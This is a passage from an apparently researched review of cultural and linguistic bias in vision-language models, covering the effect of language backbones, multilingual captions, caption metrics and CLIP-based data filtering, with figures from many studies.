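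The East Asian score rose in only two cases, both question-answering results from mBLIP, whose backbone, Bloomz, is multilingual. That fits the results for Baichuan 2, but these models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the backbone.

### Reading the hidden states

A language model chooses its next token by multiplying the vector from its last layer by a matrix that gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens technique applies the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see which words they are closest to. Ananthram and colleagues used it on the artworks with opposite emotions and counted the tokens with a probability above 40%.

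The last layer yielded 51,387 English tokens and 135 Chinese ones in the Llama 2 model that had learned to answer in Chinese, compared with 22,363 English and 12,905 Chinese tokens in the matching Baichuan 2 model. Although the Llama 2 model could write fluent Chinese, its internal response to a picture remained close to English words.

Ananthram and colleagues then compared the decoded words with the reasons annotators wrote for their choices of emotion. In the last layer of the Llama 2 model, the words were 1.76 times as similar to the English speakers' reasons as to the Chinese speakers'. The ratio was 1.30 in the Baichuan 2 model, so its words were also closer to the English reasons, but by a smaller margin.

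Chinese words might score as more similar to Chinese sentences whatever emotion they describe. This objection is weaker for the models prompted in English, because their last layers yielded only English tokens. Baichuan 2's figure was also lower than Llama 2's in that case (1.51 versus 1.78). The results are consistent with Baichuan 2 drawing on different associations, but they do not show that those associations cause its answers.

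### How far the comparison isolates language

Comparing two backbones on the same test largely cancels the effect of drawing its two halves from different benchmarks. It also cancels any advantage the models may have on the Western questions because those photographs come from MS-COCO, which also supplied part of the fusion corpus. This advantage could raise the ratios of all six models, but it cannot by itself explain why the ratio falls when only the backbone changes. The same applies to where CLIP's training pictures come from, its English captions and the pictures in the fusion corpus.

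The cancellation is incomplete if the two halves require different skills. A-OKVQA and CVQA may require different amounts of specialised knowledge, and one backbone could be relatively better at one kind of question for reasons unrelated to language. The artworks with opposite emotions avoid this problem because both groups judged the same pictures. They are the best evidence in the study, though they concern emotional reactions rather than the naming of objects or customs.

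The comparison does not control for other differences between the backbones. Baichuan 2 has a vocabulary of about 125,000 tokens, while Llama 2 has 32,000. Their developers published little about the training text beyond its languages, so Baichuan 2 may also have been trained on more English text about China. After pretraining, both models went through preference tuning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer. Baichuan 2's developers gave few details of this step. If its raters were mostly Chinese, their reactions could have shaped its answers about emotions.

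The experiment also covers only one pair of languages, with one trained model for each combination of backbone and corpus. Ananthram and colleagues chose Chinese because they found no comparable backbone for another East Asian language. They expect the bias to be even larger against cultures with less text, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

A cleaner experiment would train one language model several times and change only the text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) did this with subject matter, training a 3-billion-parameter model separately on 11 text mixtures, with 50 billion tokens each time, and then measuring its performance on visual tasks. Mixtures with more mathematics, code and academic writing generally led to higher visual accuracy. Repeating the experiment with different shares of English and Chinese would remove most of the doubts about the comparison between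 Llama 2 and Baichuan 2.

### Which component makes a model reply in English

Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues (2024), in *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?*, varied the vision encoder as well as the language model. They studied a fault in LLaVA-style models, which are more likely to answer a non-English question in English if it comes with a picture. To measure it, they asked each question once with the picture and once with a written description in its place. They used 7,740 such tasks in 14 languages. In LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, replacing the description with the picture lowered the share of replies in the right language by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. In a smaller model built on Gemma, the drop was 43 to 53 points.

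To find the cause, Hinck and colleagues trained 14 models that combined different parts:

- The backbone was Vicuna, which is mainly English, or a bilingual model: Yi for Chinese or LeoLM for German.
- The vision encoder was CLIP, which learned from English captions, or DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.
- The training data was in English or in a machine translation into Chinese or German.

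They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each change while holding the others constant. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the share of replies in the right language.

| Change | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Bilingual backbone instead of Vicuna | +17 | +7 |
| DINOv2 instead of CLIP | −20 | −11 |
| Translated training data instead of English | −16 | −37 |

Only changing the backbone helped. Surprisingly, training on Chinese or German data made models less likely to reply in those languages. Hinck and colleagues suggest that machine translation errors may have caused this, and that DINOv2 may work badly with these backbones. They also reduced the fault by changing the backbone's internal states while it answered, which is further evidence that the problem lies in the backbone.

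The regression has no separate term for how each backbone behaves without a picture. The 17-point gain therefore comes from comparing replies to pictures across backbones, and part of it could reflect a general tendency of Yi to answer in Chinese.

A reply in the right language can still have the wrong cultural content. Hinck and colleagues also examined whether the answers were correct, but the results were inconclusive, compatible with a large benefit or with none. They estimated that the Chinese-capable backbone raised accuracy by 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 7 to a gain of 50. The interval for German was even wider.

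*MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) suggests a similar explanation for newer models, which is that generative models are biased toward English because their backbones are trained on mostly English text before a vision encoder is attached. Dual encoders in the same test, whose text encoders were trained to align several languages, showed less of this bias, although the SigLIP 2 family did worse in Hindi and Japanese.

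### Training the same backbone on more languages

In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma 2 with Tower+, which is Gemma 2 after further training on multilingual text. These two backbones are more closely related than Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. They built vision-language models on both, with the same vision encoder and image-text data, and tested them on ALM-Bench, a set of questions about culturally diverse pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

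| Backbone | English: Gemma 2 | English: Tower+ | Multilingual: Gemma 2 | Multilingual: Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, pretrained | 74.3 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| 2 billion, instruction-tuned | 75.0 | 77.1 | 75.1 | 81.1 |
| 9 billion, pretrained | 79.9 | 81.3 | 79.6 | 84.4 |
| 9 billion, instruction-tuned | 79.6 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

Tower+ did better on the multilingual questions in all four comparisons, by 1.5 to 6 points. In three of them, the gain was clearly larger than in English. In the largest instruction-tuned model, however, scores rose by 4.0 points in English and 3.7 on the multilingual questions. Some of the benefit may come from general improvements due to the extra training.

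Tower+ started from Gemma 2's weights, so this comparison avoids many of the differences between Llama 2 and Baichuan 2. But Tower+ received more training in total, and its curated text may differ from Gemma 2's in quality and subject as well as language. The scores also combine Western and non-Western pictures, so they don't show whether the gap between cultures narrowed, since equal gains on every culture would raise the scores without changing the gap.

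### Translated captions and instructions

Viveiros and colleagues also tested translated captions in the first training stage, which trains only the connector between encoder and backbone. One version used about 702,000 English captions, and the other added about 368,000 high-quality translations. On the multilingual part of ALM-Bench, adding the translations lowered the score from 81.1% to 79.3% in the smaller model and from 85.2% to 84.1% in the larger one. Like the mixed corpus of Ananthram and colleagues, translated captions brought no clear cultural benefit.

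Multilingual data had a much larger effect at the later stage, when the whole model is trained. Compared with English-only training, it raised the multilingual score from 67.1% to 81.1% in the smaller model and from 81.1% to 85.2% in the larger one. Besides translations, this data included questions written about culturally relevant subjects, with matching pictures, so the gain could come from the new pictures and facts as well as from the added languages.

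In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) again separated the two stages, using three newer backbones, Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3. They trained the models on data either in English alone or in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Most of the multilingual gains came from the second stage, which trains the backbone on questions and answers. Multilingual captions in the first stage added a little.

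The gains were small and uneven. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, multilingual data raised the average score in the four other languages by 0.7 to 1.5 points. On AI2D, a test about diagrams, the gain ranged from zero for Qwen3 to 6.3 points for the larger Llama 3 model. The smaller Llama 3 model did worse on MME, a set of yes/no questions.

Not all of these changes come from the added languages. For the multilingual version, Baiamonte and colleagues used a large Qwen model to rewrite the captions and answers, including the English ones, while the baseline used the original English datasets. The larger Llama 3 model gained 5.4 points on AI2D in English, almost as much as in the other languages, which suggests that the rewriting helped.

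The choice of backbone made a bigger difference than the language of the data. After multilingual training, the Qwen3 model averaged 79.0% on MMBench in the four non-English languages, while the Llama 3 model averaged 73.3% with twice as many parameters. The Qwen3 model also led by 4.4 points in English, so most of its lead reflects general ability. All the tests were translations of general English benchmarks, so they measure how well a model works in a language such as Italian but don't test its knowledge of Italy.

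### Prompt language in newer models

No one appears to have directly repeated the six-model experiment on newer backbones, but several later studies test whether prompting an already trained model in a culturally closer language helps.

For factual questions, whether asking in the culture's own language helps seems to depend on how well the model handles that language. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,366 questions about pictures connected with Polish culture and language, then tested models on 465 of them in Polish, English and German. Qwen3.5-397B, the strongest model, scored about 7 points lower in English and in German than in Polish. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 31B also did better in Polish. Several weaker models did better in English, including Qwen3.5-9B, which gained 8.3 points. GPT-5.4 was an exception because it was strong in Polish but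 did even better in English.

This pattern resembles the contrast between Baichuan 2 and Llama 2, where the local language helped only the model that knew it well. However, the test may explain part of the pattern. The sample included 15 questions from each subcategory, so about a quarter were about the Polish language, such as its grammar, idioms and dialects. Such questions can fail to test what they were meant to test once they are translated.

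Kołos and colleagues also tested two LLaVA models with Polish-oriented backbones, LLaVA-Bielik and LLaVA-PLLuM. LLaVA-Bielik scored 59.9% on general questions about what a picture shows, compared with 78.8% for Qwen3.5-9B, but it led by 40.0% to 34.8% on Polish culture and traditions. This reversal would be expected if the Polish text had supplied cultural knowledge to a model with weaker vision. However, LLaVA-Bielik was slightly behind on history and geography, and five points behind on questions about the Polish language. Its image-text data was also Polish, which *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes as translated and filtered, so the backbone is only one possible source of the advantage.

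Results for Indian cultures were less favourable to local languages. *IndicVisionBench* (2025) reports that models did best with English questions, followed by Hindi and Bengali. Matching the language of a question to the region in the picture gave no clear advantage. In text-only tests of language models, however, *CulturALL* (2026) found that accuracy was 8.08% lower for English translations than for the original prompts in local languages.

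The later study most similar to the artwork test looks at emotions in everyday scenes, which people from different cultures may interpret differently. White lanterns, for example, suggest mourning to many people in East Asia but may look peaceful or festive to others. In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined 400 pictures with short written situations and had native speakers of seven languages choose the most fitting emotion. Prompting Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-VL-8B in the speakers' language did not reliably improve results. On the Japanese data, Gemma scored 30.5% with Japanese prompts, 44.1% with English and 39.3% with Arabic.

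This is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of Chinese prompts in the Baichuan 2 models, but the tests differ in ways that might matter. Dai and colleagues used 14 emotions. They translated the written situations from English, which could favour English prompts, and selected scenes on which other language models had given different answers in different languages.

Models from Chinese developers do not necessarily have a smaller gap either. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B matched the English speakers' choices in 50.4% of the illustrated scenes and the Chinese speakers' choices in 35.9%, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.35. Aya Vision 32B, which its developers had optimised for many languages, had a ratio of only 1.05, but the smaller version of the same model had a ratio of 1.46.

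Prompt language also changes what models write about scenes. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) reports that descriptions included an average of 10.9 objects for English prompts and 10.1 for Chinese ones. Studies of people might lead us to expect more detailed scenes from Chinese prompts, because they suggest that East Asians pay more attention to the background.

### Models that learn from pictures and text together

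Replacing the backbone requires a finished language model that has not yet seen images, and fewer new multimodal models are built from one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards native multimodal pretraining, or early fusion, and names Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 as examples. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists the later models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as including visual data in their base training.

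*More Than Seeing* points out that text and images shape the same parameters in such models. A researcher therefore has no separate language component to replace with one trained on more Chinese. Some designs, which *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) classifies as mid-fusion, keep a separate vision encoder. Even in these, the shared backbone has learned from both text and images, so replacing it would also discard what it learned from images.

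Researchers can still study the same question by training the whole model twice, with the same pictures but a different mix of languages in the text. This is too expensive for most laboratories at the largest scale, but feasible with small models. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) describes a suitable setup, with models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters. The setup controls how much text a model is trained on before its first image, and early fusion is the case where that amount is zero. Also varying the language of the text would test whether the effect of the backbone persists when a model learns language and vision together.

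Developers can also still swap the language model in systems they assemble from separate parts. Training a small connector was enough even for a backbone as large as GLM-5.2, so comparing two large backbones with different language mixes would take far less compute than training either one.

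## Captions: what descriptions in different languages mention, and what captioning models learn from them

A caption describes only part of a picture, and different writers choose different parts. One photograph in Crossmodal-3600, a collection of captions in 36 languages, shows old racing cars in a museum. An English caption describes a vintage sports car among others in a showroom. A Spanish one mentions a small silver car with the number 42, and a Thai one mentions multicoloured convertibles.

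A captioning model learns what to mention as well as how to word it, because it is trained to predict whatever the writer mentioned. If writers rarely mention the number on a car, the model does better in training by leaving it out, even when its vision encoder has detected it. Other captions for the same photographs could teach it to include the number. So if speakers of different languages tend to mention different things, a model trained mostly on English captions will learn to mention what English-speaking writers do. This would be text-origin bias, coming from the captions regardless of the model's backbone.

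Translating the captions does not remove these habits. *Image captioning in different languages* (van Miltenburg, 2024) lists non-English caption datasets in only 23 languages, not counting Crossmodal-3600. Many of these datasets are translations of English captions, including all those listed for Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. A model trained on the translated Tamil captions learns to mention what English-speaking writers chose to mention.

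Such differences are not always faults. Manea and Libovický describe a tension between cultural awareness and language neutrality, which means representing a concept the same way in every language. A model should recognise the Eiffel Tower in any language, but whether a caption should mention the sky has no single right answer, so a difference of this kind is closer to a default point of view than to an error.

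### The same photographs in seven languages

Comparing languages fairly requires captions of the same pictures, written directly in each language rather than translated. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022) provides these for 36 languages. It has 100 photographs for each language, mostly from places where people speak it, and professional annotators captioned all 3,600 photographs in every language.

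The annotators, who all read English well, first rated model-generated English captions for a batch of 15 photographs. They then saw the photographs again, one at a time and without the English text, and wrote their own captions. They all learned the same descriptive style from the rating step. Thapliyal and colleagues made the batches large enough for annotators to forget the exact English wording.

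In *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023) compared the captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They translated everything into English with GPT-4 so that the same tools could process every caption. A language model then turned each caption into a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. For the silver racing car, the objects would include the car and the show, the attributes "small" and "silver", and the relations "car at show". They then merged the scene graphs from several captions of the same photograph, counting different words for the same thing once.

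Any two people describe a picture differently, so merging their captions gives a longer list even if language makes no difference. To control for this, Ye and colleagues compared sets of captions in three languages with sets of captions in one language. If only individual habits mattered, equally large sets of both kinds should yield equally long lists. These are the average numbers of items per photograph:

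| Captions | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.59 | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| Japanese only | 3.41 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| One language, average of all seven | 2.98 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| English, French and Chinese | 3.71 | 2.41 | 2.36 |
| Several languages, average | 4.35 | 2.94 | 2.97 |

On average, the multilingual sets contained 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes than the single-language sets. Ye and colleagues attribute these percentages to adding French and Chinese captions to English ones, but their own table shows that this combination has 43% more objects and 56% more relations than English alone.

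### How much of the increase comes from language

The control is incomplete because the caption sets differ in size. Crossmodal-3600 has exactly two English captions per photograph, and usually two in each of the other languages, whereas a three-language set has three. A third caption would probably mention some new objects, whatever its language.

English captions also contain unusually little detail. They mention fewer objects than captions in any of the other six languages, so adding almost any other language helps. The Japanese captions alone list more attributes than the English, French and Chinese captions combined.

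Ye and colleagues ran a smaller, fairer test in which ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan captioned 30 photographs. Combining English captions with Japanese ones gave 8.4% more objects, 7.7% more relations and 6.5% more attributes than combining them with other English captions. Language, or the culture that goes with it, therefore seems to matter, but much less than the larger comparison suggests.

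Translation could distort the results if GPT-4 added or dropped details. Fifteen native speakers checked samples of its translations and judged that they kept 98.42% of the important information, but these samples were captions written by models, not by the human annotators. Better evidence comes from a version of the test without translation, in which Ye and colleagues converted the original captions into vectors with a multilingual text encoder. The average distance between captions of the same photograph was still larger in the multilingual sets (0.34) than in the single-language ones (0.28). However, such encoders can place languages apart for reasons unrelated to content, so the larger distance may partly reflect the languages themselves rather than what the captions mention.

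Annotators rated English captions before writing their own, which could also have influenced what they wrote. Because everyone had seen descriptions in the same style, this probably made the captions more alike across languages. It is therefore more likely to have hidden differences than created them.

### What 31 languages have in common

In *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, Berger and Ponti (2024) examined which kinds of things speakers of 31 of the languages in Crossmodal-3600 mention in their captions. They translated the captions into English and matched the nouns to 649 categories from WordNet. They also checked by hand which of 25 broad categories, such as food or furniture, each photograph showed, and ignored mentions of anything absent. In a sample of 155 captions, the method found 97% of the categories mentioned, and 97% of those it found were correct.

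Berger and Ponti measured saliency, the share of an image's captions in one language that mention a given thing. For a photograph of Balinese dancers, both Indonesian captions mention a dancer but only one of three Dutch captions does, so the saliency of "dancer" is 1 in Indonesian and 1/3 in Dutch. For each category, they then averaged saliency over all the photographs that show it.

Speakers of all the languages largely agreed on which things were most salient. Average saliency was 0.69 for animals, 0.67 for food and 0.66 for people, but 0.11 for bags and 0.07 for jewellery. The saliency of the sky varied most between languages, followed by that of plants and mountains. This fits Ye and colleagues' observation that the objects missing from English captions are often in the background.

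Captions in different languages tended to mention more similar things when the languages' speakers lived closer together, but the correlation was weak (0.34). The correlation with how closely the languages are related was weaker still (0.26). Language is thus only a rough guide to what a caption will mention, and most of the variation has other causes.

One of those causes may be the annotators. Thapliyal and colleagues describe two annotators per image in most languages, which Berger and Ponti take to mean two people per language. If they are right, a difference between Korean and German captions may reflect only the habits of four people. The same problem affects Ye and colleagues' main comparison.

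Berger and Ponti compared English and Japanese captions for MS-COCO, which has about 120,000 photographs with around five English captions each. About 2,100 annotators wrote the Japanese captions from the photographs, not from the English text. Japanese captions mentioned clothing 2.09 times as often as English ones and body parts 1.51 times as often. English captions mentioned buildings 1.42 times as often and furniture 1.39 times as often.

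Different instructions could explain some of the extra mentions of clothing, since the English-speaking annotators had to leave out unimportant details and the Japanese instructions had no such rule. But Japanese captions also mentioned clothing more often in Crossmodal-3600, where everyone followed the same guidelines. The ratio there was larger, at 3.78, perhaps because so few people wrote the captions.

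Part of the difference is visual-data bias, meaning it comes from the photographs. In all 31 languages, including English, captions mentioned more objects for photographs from Japan than for photographs from English-speaking areas. A dataset with few Japanese photographs would therefore teach a model to write sparser descriptions, even if its captions came from many languages.

### Captions written by models

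Ye and colleagues also examined captions of the same photographs from LLaVA and Google's Vertex captioning service. LLaVA is more informative because its vision encoder produces the same vectors for a photograph whatever the language of the prompt. They prompted LLaVA in English, French, German, Russian and Chinese and collected three captions per language. They excluded Japanese and Korean because LLaVA's captions in those languages were too poor.

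LLaVA's English, French and Chinese captions together mentioned 35.2% more objects than its English captions alone. For Vertex the increase was 13.2%. LLaVA had learned from images with English text, so its French and Chinese came from its backbone. The differences between its captions in each language must therefore come from text, either from what the backbone learned in that language or from how well it writes it.

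A model could also lengthen the list by inventing things. To check this, Ye and colleagues used photographs from Visual Genome, a collection whose annotators listed the objects in each picture, and counted only objects on those lists. The mixed sets still did better than three English captions, so the extra objects were not all inventions:

| Captions per photograph | LLaVA: listed objects | Vertex: listed objects |
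|---|---|---|
| Three English | 2.86 | 1.55 |
| Three French | 3.55 | 1.62 |
| Three Chinese | 2.75 | 1.60 |
| One each in English, French and Chinese | 3.71 | 1.92 |

For LLaVA, switching from English to French gives most of the improvement. Its French captions may simply be longer or more detailed. With Vertex, the mixed set clearly beats each of the three languages on its own, which suggests that captions in different languages mention different objects. But Google does not disclose how Vertex handles each language, and Vertex may use a separately trained model for each.

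### Training on captions from one language

Ye and colleagues tested more directly what a model learns from captions by changing the captions and keeping the photographs the same. They fine-tuned a separate version of GIT, a small captioning model, on captions from each of the seven languages, using the same 1,800 photographs each time and with all the captions translated into English. They trained another version on an equal mix of the languages. They then tested every version on 1,800 other photographs, using captions from each language in turn as the reference.

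The score was SPICE, which compares the scene graph of a model's caption with that of the reference captions. Precision P is the share of the model's items that match the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's items that the model covers, and the score is

F = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a model's caption has four items, the references have ten, and three match. Then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.3 and the F-score is about 0.43. An accurate detail that no reference mentions lowers precision, so the score rewards a model for mentioning the same things as the reference writers.

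The table shows the results for English and Japanese, first with captions from Vertex and then with the human captions from Crossmodal-3600. In each pair of columns, the training and reference captions come from the same source.

| Language of training captions | Vertex: English references | Vertex: Japanese references | Human: English references | Human: Japanese references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
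| English | 0.271 | 0.229 | 0.254 | 0.129 |
| Japanese | 0.212 | 0.266 | 0.144 | 0.154 |

Scores within a column are comparable because they use the same photographs and references. On the Japanese references from Vertex, the model trained on Japanese captions scored 0.27 and the one trained on English captions scored 0.23. On the English references, the model trained on English captions scored higher.

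With the Vertex captions, the best model for every language was the one trained on that language. With human captions, this held for six of the seven languages. The exception was Chinese, where the model trained on Chinese captions scored 0.124, below the models trained on French captions (0.130) and on the mix (0.131). Ye and colleagues report the same pattern for LLaVA's captions, but their LLaVA table repeats the Vertex numbers, so it adds no evidence.

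The fine-tuned models were trained on the same photographs, so the differences between them must come from the captions. This is text-origin bias in the strict sense, and it arises even when every caption is in English. Giving a model more photographs from Japan would not by itself teach it to describe them as Japanese writers do.

The models might have learned the style of GPT-4's translations from each language instead of what its speakers mention. To test this, Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a translated caption's original language. It was right 16.43% of the time, barely above the 14.29% expected by chance, so translation seems to leave few traces. But strong differences in content should also have helped the classifier, so its low accuracy suggests that these differences are small in any one caption and only become visible across many.

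The gains with human captions are also modest. On the Japanese references, for example, the model trained on French captions scored 0.146, while the one trained on Japanese captions scored 0.154. A model trained on a mix of languages scored 0.149 on the same references, so a developer would lose little by using a mix.

### Captions of culturally specific objects

Different captions of an everyday photograph may all be acceptable, but leaving out the name of a local dish or ceremony is a greater loss, because the name is often what makes the picture informative. Two sets of experiments from 2026 examined captions of such pictures, although neither changed the training captions.

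For *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens*, Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 1,152 images of Bengali food, history, films, politics and other subjects. Native speakers wrote a caption and questions for each image in standard Bangla. Language models then translated the text into English, Hindi, Urdu and five regional dialects of Bangla. Six models captioned the images in each language and dialect, and a language model scored their captions.

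Caption scores for the same images varied by language. The average across models was 59.7 out of 100 in English, 53.1 in Hindi, 50.6 in standard Bangla and 50.4 in Urdu. Most models scored even lower in dialects. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 56.2 in standard Bangla to an average of 41.4 in the dialects, although its accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by only 2.3 points.

Some of this drop may come from the scoring. A small language model produced the dialect references, and experts checked the judge's decisions only on standard Bangla. A judge that handles dialects poorly would give low scores even to good dialect captions.

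Sayeedi and colleagues also examined 200 outputs by hand, half in English and half in standard Bangla, and found notable errors in 94. In 42.6% of these, the model failed to identify a local person, object or custom, often naming something foreign or unrelated instead. In another 30.8%, it described what was visible but missed the cultural meaning. Misidentification was slightly more common in English, even though English captions had the highest average scores. They may have scored well because the judge rated relevance, clarity, conciseness and creativity, so a fluent caption could do well without the right local name.

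Multiple-choice questions can hide such gaps. In the test on Igbo culture, food was the easiest of the nine subjects on these questions but the sixth easiest for captioning.

Jiang and colleagues studied what descriptions lose by comparing those written by models with those written by museum curators. They had museum descriptions for 230 of the study's 374 objects and turned them into images in the same way as the models' descriptions. The same recogniser then classified each image by culture.

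By this measure, the models' descriptions preserved information about the culture about as well as the curators' did. The recogniser identified the culture from the original photograph but not from the image based on the description for 11.7% of objects with the curators' text and 9.1% to 11.7% with the models' text. It identified the culture only from the image based on the description for 10.9% of objects with the curators' text and 10.9% to 15.2% with the models' text.

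Jiang and colleagues conclude that models push objects towards the typical look of their culture more than curators do, but the evidence is uneven. One of the five models had the same figure as the curators, and two others exceeded it by a single object. Only GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite clearly exceeded it.

A description can fit the type of artwork but get details of the particular object wrong. One model described a figure in a Chinese wall painting as facing forward, although human readers saw it from behind. Another model attributed stone panels to ink painting and the "literati painting tradition", while the museum's account describes natural patterns in the stone. In a third case, yellow lettering on a Japanese print was described as gold. Each description would sound plausible to someone who had not seen the object.

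Jiang and colleagues gave the descriptions to a language model and asked it to identify the object each one described. It named a specific object for 32.6% of the curators' descriptions and for 7.8% to 13.0% of those written by models. But its answer matched the catalogue for only 9.6% of the curators' descriptions. The curators' descriptions therefore contained more specific-sounding details, but seldom enough to identify the object.

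Curators have records of things that a photograph does not show, so the comparison favours them. The models also had some catalogue information, which may have influenced their descriptions. For a piece of calligraphy titled *Poems on painting plum blossoms and bamboo*, a model wrote at length about the symbolism of the plants, while human readers concentrated on the writing and seals. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the title caused this. Repeating the description without the title would show how much came from the text.

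### Reference captions as a standard

Researchers usually score a caption by comparing it with captions written by people, so a caption scores higher when it shares those writers' habits. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with human captions, the model trained on English scored 0.254 against English references and 0.114 against Chinese ones for the same photographs. Some of the gap comes from translation and from GIT's earlier training in English, but a test with only English references would not reveal the gap.

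Scoring captions against translated references can understate gaps between languages. Thapliyal and colleagues trained captioning models on machine-translated captions and scored them with CIDEr, which measures how closely the words and phrases in a caption match those in its references. On MS-COCO, with machine-translated references, their best model scored 0.980 in English and 0.759 in Hindi, a ratio of about 1.3. On Crossmodal-3600, with native captions as references, it scored 0.584 in English and 0.197 in Hindi, a ratio of about 3.

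Both the photographs and the references changed, so less familiar pictures could explain part of the wider gap. Still, a model trained on translated Hindi has an advantage when the references are also translated, because its training captions and the references share the same unnatural phrasing and reflect what English captioners chose to mention.

### Scores that change with a cultural adjective

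Some metrics need no reference captions. CLIPScore, the best known, uses CLIP to measure how well a caption matches a picture. Its scores don't depend on a few caption writers, but they do reflect whatever associations CLIP learned from its training captions.

Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tested this by adding one adjective to a caption while keeping the picture the same. They selected photographs with one main object from three large collections and wrote simple captions such as "There is a bed". They then compared the scores of versions such as "an African bed" or "an American bed" with the score of a neutral caption.

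On MS-COCO photographs, the adjective "African" lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while "American" and "European" raised it by about 1%. Four other metrics were also affected. The ones trained to assess caption quality and a GPT-5-based judge gave the same ranking of adjectives, but with smaller differences.

A metric might reasonably penalize captions for claims the picture cannot confirm, but Agarwal and colleagues argue that such a penalty should affect both words equally, because nothing in the pictures confirms "American" either. In a separate check of 480 pairs covering all the kinds of change they tested, most annotators found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of cases and had no preference in 96.6%.

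However, the photographs may support some adjectives more than others. If most of them come from North American or European homes, "American bed" is true more often than "African bed", and a metric could detect this from the furniture or the room. Testing with photographs from known locations would distinguish between the two explanations. A fair metric should prefer "African" for a bed photographed in Lagos and "American" for one photographed in Chicago.

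The pattern also appeared in captions that people had written. Agarwal and colleagues collected 732 captions that already contained one of their adjectives, then removed or replaced it. CLIPScore was about 5% lower with "African" than with "American" or "European". Non-cultural words had similar effects. For MS-COCO photographs, "expensive" lowered the score by about 6.2% and "cheap" raised it by 2%.

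To look for a cause, they examined CLIP's text encoder without any pictures. They found the direction in its vector space that runs from clearly negative adjectives to clearly positive ones. Adjectives closer to the negative end tended to lower the score more, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This suggests that at least part of the effect comes from associations between words. CLIP learned those associations from captions paired with images, so the result does not show that text alone would have produced them.

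These shifts are large enough to affect comparisons between captioning systems. For two systems whose average CLIPScores differ by 0.7%, changing the cultural wording reversed which one scored higher in about 16% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the shifts by estimating how sensitive each score is to such changes and subtracting part of that estimate. With this correction, the typical shift from cultural adjectives fell from 3.4% to 2.2%.

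A caption's language can affect how models score it even more than its adjectives do. *MultiInpaintCOCO* uses pairs of pictures that differ in one object, such as a man feeding an elephant and the same man feeding a giraffe, with matching captions in 14 languages. In one test, models chose between a correct caption in another language and a wrong one in English. Most systematically favored the English caption. The bias was strongest in Gemma 3 and weakest in Qwen3-VL. English instructions may have strengthened the effect in the generative models, but dual encoders, which receive no instructions, also showed it. A metric built on such a model could rank an English caption that names the wrong animal above a Hindi caption that names the right one.

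## Language filters on image-text data: how a rule about text changes the pictures

Before training a model, developers discard most of the image-text pairs they collect from the web. Their rules mainly concern the caption's language or how well the caption matches its picture.

When a language filter discards a caption, it also discards the paired picture. This makes filtering the hardest case for separating bias that originates in the text from bias in the images. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, could change the captions while keeping the photographs fixed.

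### How developers filter pairs

A language filter runs a language identifier on every caption and keeps only the pairs with English captions. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on English-only data of this kind.

A score filter uses an existing dual encoder, usually CLIP, to compute the similarity between each picture and its caption, and keeps the pair if the similarity, which is at most 1, exceeds a threshold. LAION set the threshold at 0.3 for its first dataset and 0.28 for the English part of a later one. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.243 for one version of CLIP.

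A score filter can act as a language filter even though it contains no rule about language. Suppose someone posts a photograph of makloube with the dish's name in Arabic. A CLIP model trained on English captions has learned little about that word, so it will probably give the accurate caption a low similarity score, and the filter will drop the pair. The same photograph captioned "rice with meat" might pass.

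### Which pairs a CLIP filter excludes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues applied the CLIP filter to 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and compared how often different kinds of pair passed. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. Because the filter keeps 30% of all pairs, only about 20% of the pairs with captions in other languages can have passed. English's share of the captions must therefore have risen from 35.5% to about 57%.

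Among the other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Rarer languages generally had lower pass rates, so the filter widened an imbalance already in the pool.

Pairs from websites with non-Western country domains or servers also passed less often. When Hong and colleagues repeated the analysis with English captions only, the differences shrank. Some non-Western regions had high pass rates, though many still had low ones. Caption language therefore seems to explain part of the gap. Captioning habits may explain some of the rest. Stock photo websites had by far the highest pass rate of any category, presumably because their captions describe the pictures closely. Hong and colleagues warn that a low pass rate for a group does not prove that the filter responds to the group itself.

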